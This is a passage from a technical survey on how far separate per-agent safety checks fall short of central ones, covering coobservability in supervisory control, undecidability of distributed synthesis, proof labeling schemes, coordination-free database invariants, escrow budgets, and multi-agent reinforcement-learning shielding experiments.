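| Truck | Opening the door | Supervisor 1 sees | Supervisor 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | nothing | nothing |
| B | safe | nothing | truck B |
| C | safe | truck C | nothing |

A central supervisor with full information would open the door for B and C. The two local supervisors cannot do this without also opening it for A. Supervisor 1 must permit opening when it sees nothing, or B is kept out, and supervisor 2 must do the same to let C in. But neither sees anything when A arrives, so both permit opening then too. Coobservability fails because each supervisor is unable to distinguish A from at least one truck that should be let in.

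The designer can still have a door that opens only for B, or one that opens only for C. Neither can safely be made more permissive, and neither includes the other. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) gives an abstract example with the same structure. In general, two coobservable behaviours can combine into one that is not coobservable, so a single most permissive set of supervisors may not exist. The same conflict arises between product sets when two agents act at once, but here it comes entirely from what the supervisors can see.

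Small changes make the local supervisors as good as the central one. If supervisor 1 could also see truck A, it could block the door for A and permit it otherwise, while supervisor 2 always permitted it. It would also be enough for supervisor 2 to send supervisor 1 a single bit saying whether it has seen B. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) gives a general method, which adds messages about selected events until the requirement splits into local ones. It also gives conditions under which the result matches the central optimum.

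Another option is to change how the supervisors' decisions combine. If one permission is enough to open the door, supervisor 1 can give it on seeing C and supervisor 2 on seeing B, and nobody opens the door for A. This rule would fail if A were the only safe truck, because one of the supervisors would have to permit opening on seeing nothing, which would also let in B or C. Requiring both permissions would work in that case, since each supervisor could block the truck it sees. Changing the combination rule helps only when supervisors share control of an event. If each agent's check governs only that agent's actions, the agent must be able to tell from its own observations whether each action is legal.

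Cai and colleagues avoid the choice between competing solutions by imposing a stricter condition, relative coobservability. Behaviours that meet it can always be merged, so a largest one exists, and the paper gives an algorithm to compute it. But that largest behaviour may be empty even when useful coobservable behaviours exist. In the warehouse, if the condition takes all three arrivals into account, the door never opens. Opening it for B would require supervisor 1 to permit the door to open in a situation it cannot distinguish from A's arrival, and the condition forbids that even though supervisor 2 could have stopped A.

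A designer can also specify a minimum, the behaviour the system must allow. Rudie and Willems describe a problem with this lower bound and an upper bound of everything that is legal. If every beginning of a legal history is also legal, the designer can compute the smallest controllable and coobservable behaviour that contains the minimum, then test whether all of it is legal. The test succeeds if the minimum is opening for B, but if the minimum is opening for both B and C, the smallest such behaviour also includes opening for A, so the test fails. This approach suits a designer who knows which tasks the team must be able to do and cares less about keeping every other safe action.

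Rudie and Willems prove that checking whether a given behaviour is coobservable takes polynomial time for finite systems with such legal histories. However, they find no polynomial-time method for constructing the supervisors, even when a solution exists, or for testing whether the problem with two bounds has a solution.

### No general method for computing the best checks

*Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) shows that a tool for turning a safety requirement and a task into local programs that satisfy both cannot work in every case. The input is a network of processors and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every request eventually receives an answer". The problem is to decide whether finite-state programs, one for each processor, can together meet the specification whatever the environment does. This is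 undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs.

*Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) contains a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two processes must print the successive steps of a computer program's run, one symbol at a time, and the environment can pause either of them. Neither process can observe how far the other has got. The specification requires their printouts to agree when they are at the same step, and to differ by exactly one correct step when one is a step behind. Since neither process can tell which comparison applies, they can satisfy both only by printing the program's true run. If the specification also requires the run to end, suitable processes exist exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

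The structure behind this proof is common. *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner and Schewe, calls it an information fork, in which two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce. The paper proves that the problem is decidable for a network if and only if it contains no such fork. For example, a two-way ring of five processes has a fork, but a ring of four does not. Two robots with separate cameras form a fork unless one of them can work out everything the other sees.

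Safety requirements, which only rule out bad events, are sometimes easier. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a class of them is decidable when the processes have no inputs in common, even if the network contains forks. This class becomes undecidable again in networks where a third process receives the inputs of both branches of a fork. If the specification never refers to the next step, a useful class of safety and task requirements is decidable for every network, although the worst cases take exponential time or more.

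In supervisory control, Komenda and Masopust report that an algorithm can decide whether local supervisors can enforce a safety requirement, but that the problem becomes undecidable once the system must also always be able to finish its task. The harder problem matters for any measure of lost capability, because a team that does nothing is often safe but gets no work done.

Even combining the agents' observations afterwards may not be enough to check a constraint. *Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) gives an example in which one observer sees only event a and another sees only event b. If both events occur, the two records are the same whichever came first, so even someone who has both records cannot check a requirement that a must come before b. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) had already proved that no algorithm can decide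 in general whether the records of two or more observers suffice to tell legal behaviour from illegal, although the question is decidable for one observer. The undecidability carries over to a related control problem, because controllers that cannot exchange messages may still signal to each other by enabling and disabling events.

Despite these theorems, a particular team may still have good checks, and someone may be able to find them. If the designer limits each check to a fixed amount of memory, a finite system has only finitely many candidates, and a program can test them all. But when none of them works, no general algorithm can tell whether checks with more memory would. Anyone who promises to compute the best per-agent checks therefore has to state the restrictions, such as a network without forks, a limited class of requirements or a fixed memory. Even whether a system fits a convenient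 special case can be undecidable. Miao, Komenda and colleagues prove this in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* for two conditions that designers use to break large supervision problems into parts.

Full communication avoids the problem because the agents can then act as one controller. Peled and Schewe (2011), in *Practical Distributed Control Synthesis*, propose a compromise in which agents decide locally where they can and communicate only when a decision requires it.

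### When local information is enough

For linear systems, a condition called quadratic invariance identifies cases in which designers can efficiently compute the best linear local controllers. It was introduced by Rotkowitz and Lall (2006), in *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control*. Let G describe how the controllers' actions affect their measurements, and let K describe how they turn measurements into actions. S is the set of all K in which every controller uses only the information available to it. S is quadratically invariant under G if

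KGK ∈ S for every K in S.

The product KGK describes a signal's path once around the system. A controller acts on a measurement, the action affects another measurement, and a controller acts on that one. The condition requires that this path link a measurement only to controllers that S allows to use it. Witsenhausen's problem violates the condition. The first controller's action affects the second one's measurement, so KGK contains a link from x<sub>0</sub> to u<sub>2</sub>, but the second controller has no access to x<sub>0</sub>. Giving it access would satisfy the condition and, in this case, reduce the cost to zero.

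*On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) explains that, when the condition holds, a change of variables turns the search for the best linear controllers into a convex problem, which has no inferior local optima. Lessard and Lall (2013), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, show that the condition is also necessary for this change of variables to give a convex set. However, the condition does not limit how much performance is lost relative to a central controller, so even the best controllers a computer can find may perform badly if their information is old.

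Rotkowitz and colleagues (2010) show that, in a network with delays, the condition holds if a message takes no longer to travel between any two subsystems than the physical effect of an action does, and if relaying a message through a third subsystem is never quicker than sending it directly. In a convoy, for example, a radio message about braking can reach the next car well before the gap between the cars closes.

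Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems*, do bound the loss against central control. Their agents sit on a graph, and each agent's state directly affects only its neighbours. One of their examples is a building in which every zone has its own heating and exchanges heat with the zones next to it. The designer computes the best central controller, which sets each zone's heating from the temperatures of all zones, and then deletes every term that refers to a zone more than κ steps away. With κ = 0, each zone uses only its own measurements. If κ is large enough, the extra cost satisfies

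J<sub>κ</sub> − J* ≤ Γδ<sup>κ</sup>‖x‖².

Here J* is the cost under central control, J<sub>κ</sub> is the cost after the deletion, and x is the initial disturbance. Γ and δ are constants that depend on the system. Because δ is below 1, the bound shrinks exponentially as the agents receive information from further away.

The theorem assumes that the effects of states and actions are bounded and that every control action carries some cost. Some controller must be able to bring the whole system back to rest, and any disturbance that would otherwise persist must show up in the cost. The number of agents at distance d must also grow more slowly than exponentially with d. Grids of any size meet this requirement, but in a branching tree the number of distant agents can grow as fast as their individual influence fades. κ must also exceed a minimum that depends on the system, below which the theorem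 does not guarantee even stability.

If the constants in these assumptions do not depend on the number of agents, neither do Γ, δ or the minimum κ. Each zone in a larger building then needs no wider view to achieve the same bound, provided the initial disturbance has the same total size. The bound can still shrink slowly as the view widens. In Shin and colleagues' formula, δ is always above one half, so reducing the bound tenfold takes at least four more steps of distance. They note that the true loss may shrink faster. As the system gets closer to being impossible to stabilise, δ approaches 1 and widening the view helps less.

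The loss is small because, under Shin and colleagues' assumptions, the best central controller's response to an agent shrinks exponentially with distance, so ignoring distant agents changes the controller's actions very little. Shin and colleagues reject the explanation that disturbances take time to cross the network, since the best central controller anticipates disturbances and may respond at once to an agent at the far end.

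The theorem covers costs but not hard safety limits, so it can show that temperatures stay close to their targets at little extra cost, but it cannot guarantee that every zone stays at or below 30 degrees. Shin and colleagues leave such constraints to future work because the available mathematics covers them only near a given solution or under strong assumptions. A limit on the whole team also changes the graph. If all zones share one power supply, every zone can affect what is safe for every other, so they all become neighbours. Distance then no longer indicates which agents matter, and a controller that sees all its neighbours sees the entire team.

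The favourable results therefore depend on how agents affect one another. Local control works well in the heated building because distant zones have little effect on the best action, and the convoy problem is tractable because messages travel at least as fast as physical effects. The two robots at the crossing have neither advantage, because each robot's choice determines whether the other's is safe, and neither can learn of the other's choice before being affected by it.

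## Distributed constraint satisfaction: what agents can verify among neighbours

Two robots at a crossing could avoid a collision if each learned the other's choice before moving. In many teams, an agent can compare its choice with those of a few neighbours, although no monitor sees every agent. Distributed constraint satisfaction studies such teams. Each agent chooses the value of a variable, such as the time of a meeting. A constraint specifies which combinations of values are acceptable for some of the agents, often just two, and the team must find values that satisfy every constraint. In distributed constraint optimisation, each constraint instead gives a reward that depends on the values chosen, and the team tries to maximise the total reward.

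Suppose three software agents schedule two meetings, one between the owners of agents 1 and 2 and the other between the owners of agents 2 and 3. Each agent keeps either the morning or the afternoon free, and a meeting takes place only if both owners are free in the same half of the day. If both meetings are mandatory, all three agents must pick the morning or all three must pick the afternoon, so only two of the eight joint actions are acceptable.

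Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can tell from its own choice alone whether "morning" is acceptable, but they can find out by comparing choices. If agents 2 and 3 do the same, the two comparisons together allow exactly the schedules that a joint check would allow, even though agents 1 and 3 never communicate. Without any comparisons, the designer would have to fix the half-day in advance, so separate permissions could allow only one of the two schedules.

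### Improving a plan in small groups

Verifying a plan among neighbours is easier than finding the best one. *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Pearce and Tambe, 2007) gives a three-agent example whose rewards can be applied to the two meetings. The meeting between agents 1 and 2 is worth 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, the meeting between agents 2 and 3 is worth 20 in the morning and 11 in the afternoon, and a missed meeting is worth nothing. The all-morning schedule earns 30 and the all-afternoon schedule earns 16.

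If the agents have settled on the afternoon, none of them can improve the total by switching alone, since each switch loses at least one meeting. Agents 2 and 3 can improve it by switching together, which gives up the meeting with agent 1 but raises the total to 20. Agent 1 then has a reason to switch too, which raises the total to 30.

A joint action is k-optimal if no group of k or fewer agents can raise the team's total by changing their actions while everyone else stays put. The all-afternoon schedule is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal. Pearce and Tambe prove that when every constraint involves two agents and no reward is negative, any k-optimal joint action a satisfies

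R(a) ≥ (k − 1)/(2n − k − 1) × R(a*),

where n is the number of agents, a* is the best joint action, R is the team's total reward, and k is at least 2 and less than n.

The proof works by averaging. With five agents and k = 3, there are ten possible groups of three. In each of ten trials, a different group switches from a to its part of a*, while the other two agents stay with a. Any given pair of agents earns its reward under a* in the three trials where both switch, and its reward under a in the one trial where neither does. In the other six, it earns at least zero. The ten totals therefore add up to at least 3R(a*) + R(a), and none exceeds R(a), because a is 3-optimal. So 10R(a) ≥ 3R(a*) + R(a), which means R(a) is at least a third of R(a*).

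The guarantee improves if the designer knows which agents share constraints. In a ring, each agent shares constraints with two others, and the fraction is (k − 1)/(k + 1). In a star, every constraint involves one central agent, and the fraction is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For ten agents, the guaranteed shares of the best value are:

| Largest group that can change together (k) | Any network | Ring | Star |
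|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no guarantee) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/17, or 6% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 1/8, or 13% | 50% | 22% |
| 5 | 2/7, or 29% | 67% | 44% |
| 7 | 1/2, or 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 9 | 4/5, or 80% | 80% | 89% |

The ring figures do not depend on team size, so groups of three guarantee at least half the best value whether the ring has ten agents or ten thousand. But if every agent shares constraints with every other, the guarantee for groups of three shrinks towards zero as the team grows.

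These are worst cases, and typical outcomes can be far better. Pearce and Tambe show that the general bound is exact by constructing a team that meets it. For n = 10 and k = 5, each agent picks 0 or 1, and each of the 45 pairs earns 1 if both pick 1, 2/7 if both pick 0, and nothing otherwise. If all ten agents pick 0, they earn 2/7 of the best possible total, and no group of five can raise the total by changing its choices.

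But suppose that each agent chooses its starting action by coin flip, and that the agents then take turns, each switching whenever its switch alone raises the total. The team ends up at all zeros only if at most two agents start with 1, which happens in 5.5% of starts. Otherwise it reaches the best joint action, so it averages 96% of the best value. The three scheduling agents do worse under the same procedure. If they take turns in numerical order, half of the starting schedules lead to the morning and half to the afternoon, for an average of 23 out of 30, or 77%. These averages don't apply to a team that has already adopted the inferior plan, because it stays there.

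Pearce and Tambe derive only guarantees and report no average rewards from running such algorithms. *Solving DCOPs with Distributed Large Neighborhood Search* (2017) compares algorithms by experiment and reports that its own method, T-DBR, found better solutions than the region-optimal family, which optimises within limited groups of agents. This ranking alone does not show how far the region-optimal solutions fall short of the best value.

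These results concern which changes a small group can justify, not which actions the agents are permitted to take. In Pearce and Tambe's setting, every group can see what its neighbours are doing and no action is forbidden, so their fraction does not bound the optimality gap V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub>. The risk of getting stuck does carry over, because a reviewer who judges each agent's change on its own merits, with everyone else's actions held fixed, can block every route to a better plan. Reviewing changes that larger groups make together opens some of those routes.

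Hard safety limits make this risk worse. The scheduling agents moved from the afternoon to the morning by temporarily dropping a meeting. If both meetings are mandatory, no group of two can move, and the team can get stuck in the afternoon even if the morning is worth a thousand times as much. The theorem does not cover this case because it excludes infinite costs, the natural way to express a forbidden combination.

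### Certificates for properties of the whole team

Some requirements do not break up into constraints between neighbours. Suppose each agent in a network forwards alarms to one neighbour, its parent, and every alarm must end up at a single base station. The forwarding links must then form a spanning tree, which connects all the agents to one root without loops. If three agents forward to one another in a circle, their alarms never reach the base station. Yet each agent sees only that it has a parent and receives alarms from another agent, as it might in a working network.

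*Proof labeling schemes* (Korman, Kutten and Peleg, 2010) studies how to make such properties checkable. One algorithm, which may use information about the whole network, gives each agent a short certificate. Each agent runs a second algorithm that compares its certificate with those of its neighbours. *Locally Checkable Proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011) uses a slightly stronger model in which agents can see everything within a fixed distance. In both models, if the property holds, some set of certificates makes every agent accept. If it does not hold, at least one agent rejects, whatever the certificates contain.

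For the spanning tree, each agent's certificate contains the root's identity and the agent's distance from the root along the tree. Suppose the root A is the base station, B and C forward to A, D forwards to B, and E forwards to D. Their distances are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Each agent checks that its neighbours name the same root and that its parent's distance is one less than its own. An agent with distance 0 checks instead that it is the named root and has no parent.

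If B starts forwarding to E, it creates the loop B, E, D. No new certificates would pass the check, because the distances would have to fall by one at every step around the loop and still return to the starting value. Two separate trees would also fail. If their certificates list different roots, two neighbours somewhere in the network will disagree. If they list the same root, the root of the other tree will find that it is not the agent listed. With 1,000 agents, an identity and a distance take ten bits each, so every agent carries 20 bits.

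Göös and Suomela prove that no scheme can do this with fewer bits, apart from a constant factor. They apply the same argument to certifying that a network has exactly one leader. If certificates are too short, the same patterns of certificates recur in different small rings, each with one leader. Cutting two well-chosen rings where the patterns match and joining them produces a larger ring with two leaders. Every agent in the larger ring still accepts, because it sees what it would see in some valid small ring.

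Other properties need far more. Suppose a link between two agents means that they need different time slots, as in a timetable. Then the certificate sizes are roughly as follows, with constant factors ignored in the last column:

| Property to verify | Bits per agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linked agents have picked different slots | 0 | 0 |
| Two slots are enough for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| The forwarding links form a spanning tree | log n | 10 |
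| Two slots are not enough | log n | 10 |
| Three slots are not enough | at least n²/log n | 100,000 |
| The network has a symmetry | n² | 1,000,000 |

A valid timetable proves that three slots are enough, and each agent needs only two bits to record its slot. Proving that no such timetable exists takes almost as much information as a map of the entire network. A map is enough to verify any computable property of a connected network, because each agent can confirm that its neighbours hold the same map and then run its own copy of the joint check.

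Many team limits need only short certificates. Göös and Suomela use counters along a spanning tree to let every agent verify how many agents there are, and the same method works for a shared budget. Each agent's certificate also states the total planned spending of that agent and everyone below it in the tree. The agent checks that this total equals its own spending plus the totals of the agents directly below it, and the root also compares its total with the budget. A similar count verifies that an even number of agents act. Under both rules, separate permissions for ten agents exclude nearly all the safe joint actions, but neighbours with certificates can verify all of them.

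Unlike permissions, which exist before the agents choose, a certificate describes choices already made. To use certificates as a safety check, agents must announce their planned actions, wait for new certificates, and then wait again in case anyone rejects. A single rejection must reach every agent before they act, which can take as many rounds of messages as the network's diameter. Korman and colleagues also found, in a conference version of their paper, that verification sometimes takes more bits than the original computation.

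The scheme also depends on every agent running its check honestly. In the forwarding loop, someone could arrange false distances so that only one agent's parent check fails, and if that agent is faulty, nobody raises an alarm. Certificates for a fixed network can also go out of date. *Reactive PLS for Distributed Decision* (Chen, Dolev and Kutten, 2020) extends the method to systems that keep changing, with token passing between agents as its main example.

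### Rules that database copies can keep without coordination

Companies often keep copies of a database in several data centres and let each copy accept changes before syncing with the others. Suppose an account holds $100 and its balance must never fall below zero. Two copies each approve a $60 withdrawal and record a valid balance of $40, but when their records are merged, the account is $20 overdrawn. If both transactions had been deposits, merging them could not have taken the balance below zero.

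*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) turns this difference into a general test called invariant confluence. Two copies start from the same valid state, and each makes only changes that keep its own state valid. If merging the results always gives a valid state, the operations are invariant confluent with respect to the rule. This resembles the condition for a product set, since every combination of locally acceptable choices must be acceptable.

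Bailis and colleagues prove that the test succeeds if and only if some implementation can keep the rule while meeting three conditions: copies never wait for each other, they eventually agree, and each refuses an operation only if it would break the rule in its local state.

Whether copies can maintain a rule without coordinating depends on the operation as well as the rule. If users choose their own usernames, two copies may accept the same name, so uniqueness requires coordination. If the system assigns identity numbers, each copy can draw from its own range and duplicates never arise. Adding an employee to an existing department is safe as long as nobody can delete departments. Deleting a department is unsafe because another copy may be adding an employee to it at the same time, but it becomes safe if the deletion also removes every employee record that refers to the department.

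Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard benchmark that models a wholesale supplier, to see how often real workloads need coordination. Ten of its twelve rules pass the test. The other two require consecutive order numbers, so their prototype gives each order a temporary number and assigns the final one at a single server just before the order is complete. On eight servers the prototype reached 640,000 orders per second, while a version that locked records across servers levelled off at about 40,000.

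Bailis and colleagues also looked at the other fourteen workloads in OLTP-Bench. In nine, the operations involved no integrity rules. One had the same rules as TPC-C, and two implied a need for unique numbers. The last two were research benchmarks designed to test strict ordering of transactions. These counts are encouraging, but they think the benchmarks probably leave some rules unstated. The counts also don't measure how much business depends on each rule, so a bank might have a hundred rules that need no coordination and still have to coordinate every withdrawal.

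*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) places invariant confluence within a broader theory of when coordination is necessary. Its central idea is a commitment, a decision that rules out an outcome and leaves no possible outcome that includes it. In an election with three voters, announcing "no majority yet" after two votes is not a commitment, because a later result can add to it. Closing the polls at that point is a commitment, and so is paying out the last $60 in an account, which rules out paying the same money to somebody else.

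### Dividing a balance into transferable rights

Servers can prevent overdrafts if they may refuse withdrawals that look valid. In a method called escrow, the bank divides the right to withdraw the balance among the servers. In an example from Bailis and colleagues, five servers each receive $20 of a $100 balance. Each can then pay out up to $20 without asking the others, and the account cannot go below zero. However, a server must turn away or delay a customer who wants $30, even though the account holds enough.

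If the shares never changed, this would be the equal division of a budget analysed earlier. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015), however, servers can transfer their rights to each other. A server that runs low requests half the difference between their holdings from a server with more, which never transfers more than half of what it has. If one server has spent its $20 and another still has its full $20, the second transfers $10 to the first. A deposit creates new rights at the server that receives it.

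Each transfer replaces one product set with another whose caps still add up to no more than the balance. Only the two servers exchanging rights have to take part. Transfers remain safe when information is out of date, because each server keeps the record of the rights it has spent or given away. Its information about rights sent by others may be delayed, so it can underestimate its holdings but never overestimate them.

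Balegas and colleagues tested this in three data centres, in the eastern and western United States and in Europe. Under light load, their server-based version added about 2 milliseconds to each operation compared with copies that did not enforce the limit. A round trip between data centres took 80 to 163 milliseconds. In a run that started with 6,000 units and only subtracted, most operations stayed fast, but servers occasionally had to fetch more rights, and these delays became more frequent as the units ran out. The escrow system never broke the limit, while ordinary copies, which read the balance and then subtracted from it, broke it by larger amounts when more clients were active.

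So as long as the servers can reach each other, escrow restores most of the lost capability, with occasional delays. A network failure brings the loss back, because each side can then spend only its own rights, and those held by an unreachable data centre are unavailable to the others until it returns. In the five-server example, a customer who can reach only one isolated server can withdraw at most a fifth of the original balance.

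Some robot teams divide a permitted risk of collision in the same way. *Stingray* (2025) uses a related kind of counter for cryptocurrency accounts, so that payments from one balance can proceed without network-wide agreement on their order. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, apply escrow to AI agents that delegate paid work to one another. They prove that agents can keep spending while disconnected only if each already holds its own exclusive share. An agent that is cut off cannot tell whether another has already spent a shared unit, so both could spend it.

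Zhu and Wang also show how a team can overspend a correctly divided budget. Suppose a coordinator is allowed two paid calls and gives one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its call. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost, and the coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed and returns A's permission to the pool. B uses that permission too, and then A's original payment goes through, so the team has made three payments when it was allowed two.

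Their remedy is to keep A's unit reserved until there is reliable proof that the payment did not happen. If no proof ever arrives, the unit is permanently lost, even if A never spent it.

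## Shielding experiments that measure the loss

The escrow servers could pass spending rights to each other while they worked. Most per-agent shields don't allow this, because the designer fixes every agent's permissions before the agents start. Researchers have trained teams under these shields and compared their returns with those of teams that had a central shield or none. Nearly all of these experiments involve a few agents that must not collide on a small grid.

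### A shield for each patch of floor

The earliest comparison, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested factored shields, each of which jointly checks the agents in one part of the map. In this test, each shield covered a three-by-three block of cells. When an agent tries to cross a border, two shields must allow the move, one for the block it is leaving and one for the block it is entering. If either blocks the move, the agent stays put. Because a departing agent may be blocked by the next shield, the shield for its current block cannot let another agent into its cell in the same step. Agents in the middle of a block lose nothing compared with a central shield, but agents at a border may have to wait.

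Two agents had to cross four maps, each heading for its own target. An agent earned 100 for arriving and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The average returns after training were:

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Block shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |

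Only the unshielded agents collided. On the first three maps, teams under block shields earned about 3% less than teams under a central shield. On the MIT map they earned almost 50% less, although the researchers describe the policies as similar in quality.

Waiting at borders explains little of the loss on MIT, because teams under block shields needed only 1.6 more steps there. In the other seven shielded results, the return is within 2.5 points of 100 minus the number of steps. On MIT with block shields, it is 32 points below that. Three or four extra bumps into walls per agent, which a collision shield does not control, would account for the difference. The loss on MIT therefore looks like a failure of learning. The unshielded teams had learning problems too, since they earned less than centrally shielded teams on three of the four maps despite having more actions to choose from.

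The same study put four agents in an open space, which was too many for the researchers to compute a central shield. In the "antipodal" task, unshielded agents earned more than agents under block shields, but they collided about 14,400 times over 20,000 training episodes. A collision subtracted only 1 point, and the rest of the reward depended on how close each agent was to its target, so agents may have earned more by forcing their way through. In the "cross" task, unshielded agents collided about 200 times, and returns were similar with and without shields. Without a central shield for comparison, we can't tell how much of the shielded agents' lower return in antipodal comes from avoiding collisions and how much from the borders between blocks.

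Raising the penalty for collisions did not work as well as a shield. Agents that learned independently still collided sometimes, and on the MIT and SUNY maps they stopped pursuing their targets to avoid the penalty.

### Splitting a central shield between two agents

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues removed the monitor altogether. Their procedure for building up lists of actions, described earlier, rejects any action that would create an unsafe combination. It also rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to work out the shield's next internal state from its own observations. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see only whether water is flowing. If an open valve sometimes passes no water by chance, an agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether a teammate closed the valve, so it may not know the shield's next state.

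Melcer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents that have three actions each, here called a, b and c. The procedure starts by allowing the pair (a,a). It then adds b to agent 1's list of allowed actions, because (b,a) is safe, and rejects c, because (c,a) may lead to an unsafe state. For agent 2, it rejects b, because allowing (a,b) and (b,b) would leave the agents unable to tell which shield state came next. It adds c, because (a,c) and (b,c) are safe and the agents can still tell the next shield state. It never considers (c,c), because it has already rejected c for agent 1. The finished shields allow four joint actions.

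The procedure ignores rewards, so an experiment with these shields measures the loss for one arbitrary choice of lists. Another choice might result in a smaller loss.

For the grid experiments, Melcer and colleagues computed a single collision shield that uses only the agents' relative positions, so it works on any map. Each observation belongs to just one state of this shield, so every action passes the second test, and the loss of joint actions comes entirely from requiring a product set. Each agent can move in four directions or stay put, which makes 25 joint actions. On average, the per-agent shields allow 22.07 of these and the central shield allows 23.30, which gives the 95% permissiveness reported earlier. The per-agent shields therefore forbid 72% more joint actions than the central shield does (2.93 against 1.70).

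A short calculation shows how much the agents lose when they are close together. If walls are ignored, two agents can collide at the next step only when they are at most two moves apart. This leaves three kinds of encounter:

| Relative position | Safe joint actions | Largest product set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| In line, with one cell between them | 24 | 20 | 83% |
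| Diagonally adjacent | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Further apart | 25 | 25 | 100% |

Diagonal neighbours could meet in either of two cells, so the best product set takes one move away from each agent.

On an open 10-by-10 grid, two agents in random positions are close enough to collide about 10% of the time. The best separate checks have an average permissiveness of 97.7% over all positions, and 99.4% on a 20-by-20 grid. The larger grid raises the average without changing what happens in any encounter. An average over states can therefore approach 100% even if a team loses almost a third of its safe options whenever two agents meet at a corner.

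Adalat and colleagues add that a shorter list of allowed actions can even make good coordination easier to learn.

### Returns in eight grid settings

Melcer and colleagues trained two agents on the same four maps, with either fixed or random starting positions. The agents learned independently for 2.5 million steps, and the researchers repeated the training ten times per setting. Both agents earned 100 when both had reached their goals. The table gives average returns with their standard errors, which indicate how much chance differences between training runs might have shifted each average.

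| Start and map | Central shield | Per-agent shields | No shield | Collisions without a shield, per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed, MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Fixed, SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| Random, ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
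| Random, MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Random, SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 82.8 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 2.6 |

On average, teams under per-agent shields earned about 3% less reward than teams under the central shield. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better, because the best result's lead is generally within the margin of error.

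That description fits four of the eight settings. In the other four, the difference between the two shields is more than twice its standard error, which chance would produce in roughly one setting in twenty. The central shield is ahead by 8.1 points on Pentagon with random starts (2.3 standard errors) and by 5.0 on SUNY with random starts (2.9). The per-agent shields are ahead by 3.3 points on SUNY with fixed starts and by 0.6 on MIT with random starts, both just over two standard errors. None of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for eight comparisons. But the average difference over all eight settings is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain all of it.

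An optimality gap is never negative, so it can't explain the two results in which per-agent shields did better. If those results are real, the type of shield also affects how well agents learn, and that effect can favour either type. The losses on Pentagon and SUNY may then also be partly or wholly due to differences in learning.

The spread of the Pentagon results suggests that training was less reliable under per-agent shields. With fixed starts, the standard error is 5.8 under per-agent shields and 0.4 under the central shield. Nine training runs with returns near 88 and one near 30 would produce the reported average and standard error. If so, a developer who discards failed runs would lose about 1 point instead of 7. With random starts, a single bad run cannot explain the result, and several of the ten runs must have fallen short.

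A standard planning algorithm could settle the question without any training by computing the best return under each shield, V<sub>joint</sub> and V<sub>sep</sub>, exactly. The largest map has at most 230 cells, so two agents have fewer than 53,000 joint positions. Until someone does this computation, 3% is a reasonable estimate of what a team of two loses on such maps in practice, with most of the loss on two of the four maps.

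### A task where per-agent shields did better

In a second experiment by Melcer and colleagues, the two agents are particles with momentum. Each action changes an agent's velocity, so a collision may become unavoidable several steps before it happens. The agents must also stay within ten units of each other in each direction. The central shield allows 21.67 joint actions on average, and the per-agent shields allow 20.81, or 96% as many. When the agents could observe both positions and velocities, both kinds of shield gave average returns of 91.6 with fixed starts and 94.6 with random starts.

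When the agents could observe only positions, those with per-agent shields earned more than those under the central shield. They averaged 82.8 against 70.9 with fixed starts, and 80.5 against 70.8 with random starts. The random-start difference was more than four standard errors over 50 training runs. Unshielded agents averaged 33.2 with random starts and broke the safety rule more than once per episode.

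Melcer and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason per-agent shields can perform as well as a central one. A central shield may allow an agent's move at one step and override the same move later because of what a teammate chose. The agent cannot see the cause, so the environment's rules seem to keep changing, which makes learning harder. A per-agent shield responds only to what the agent can observe.

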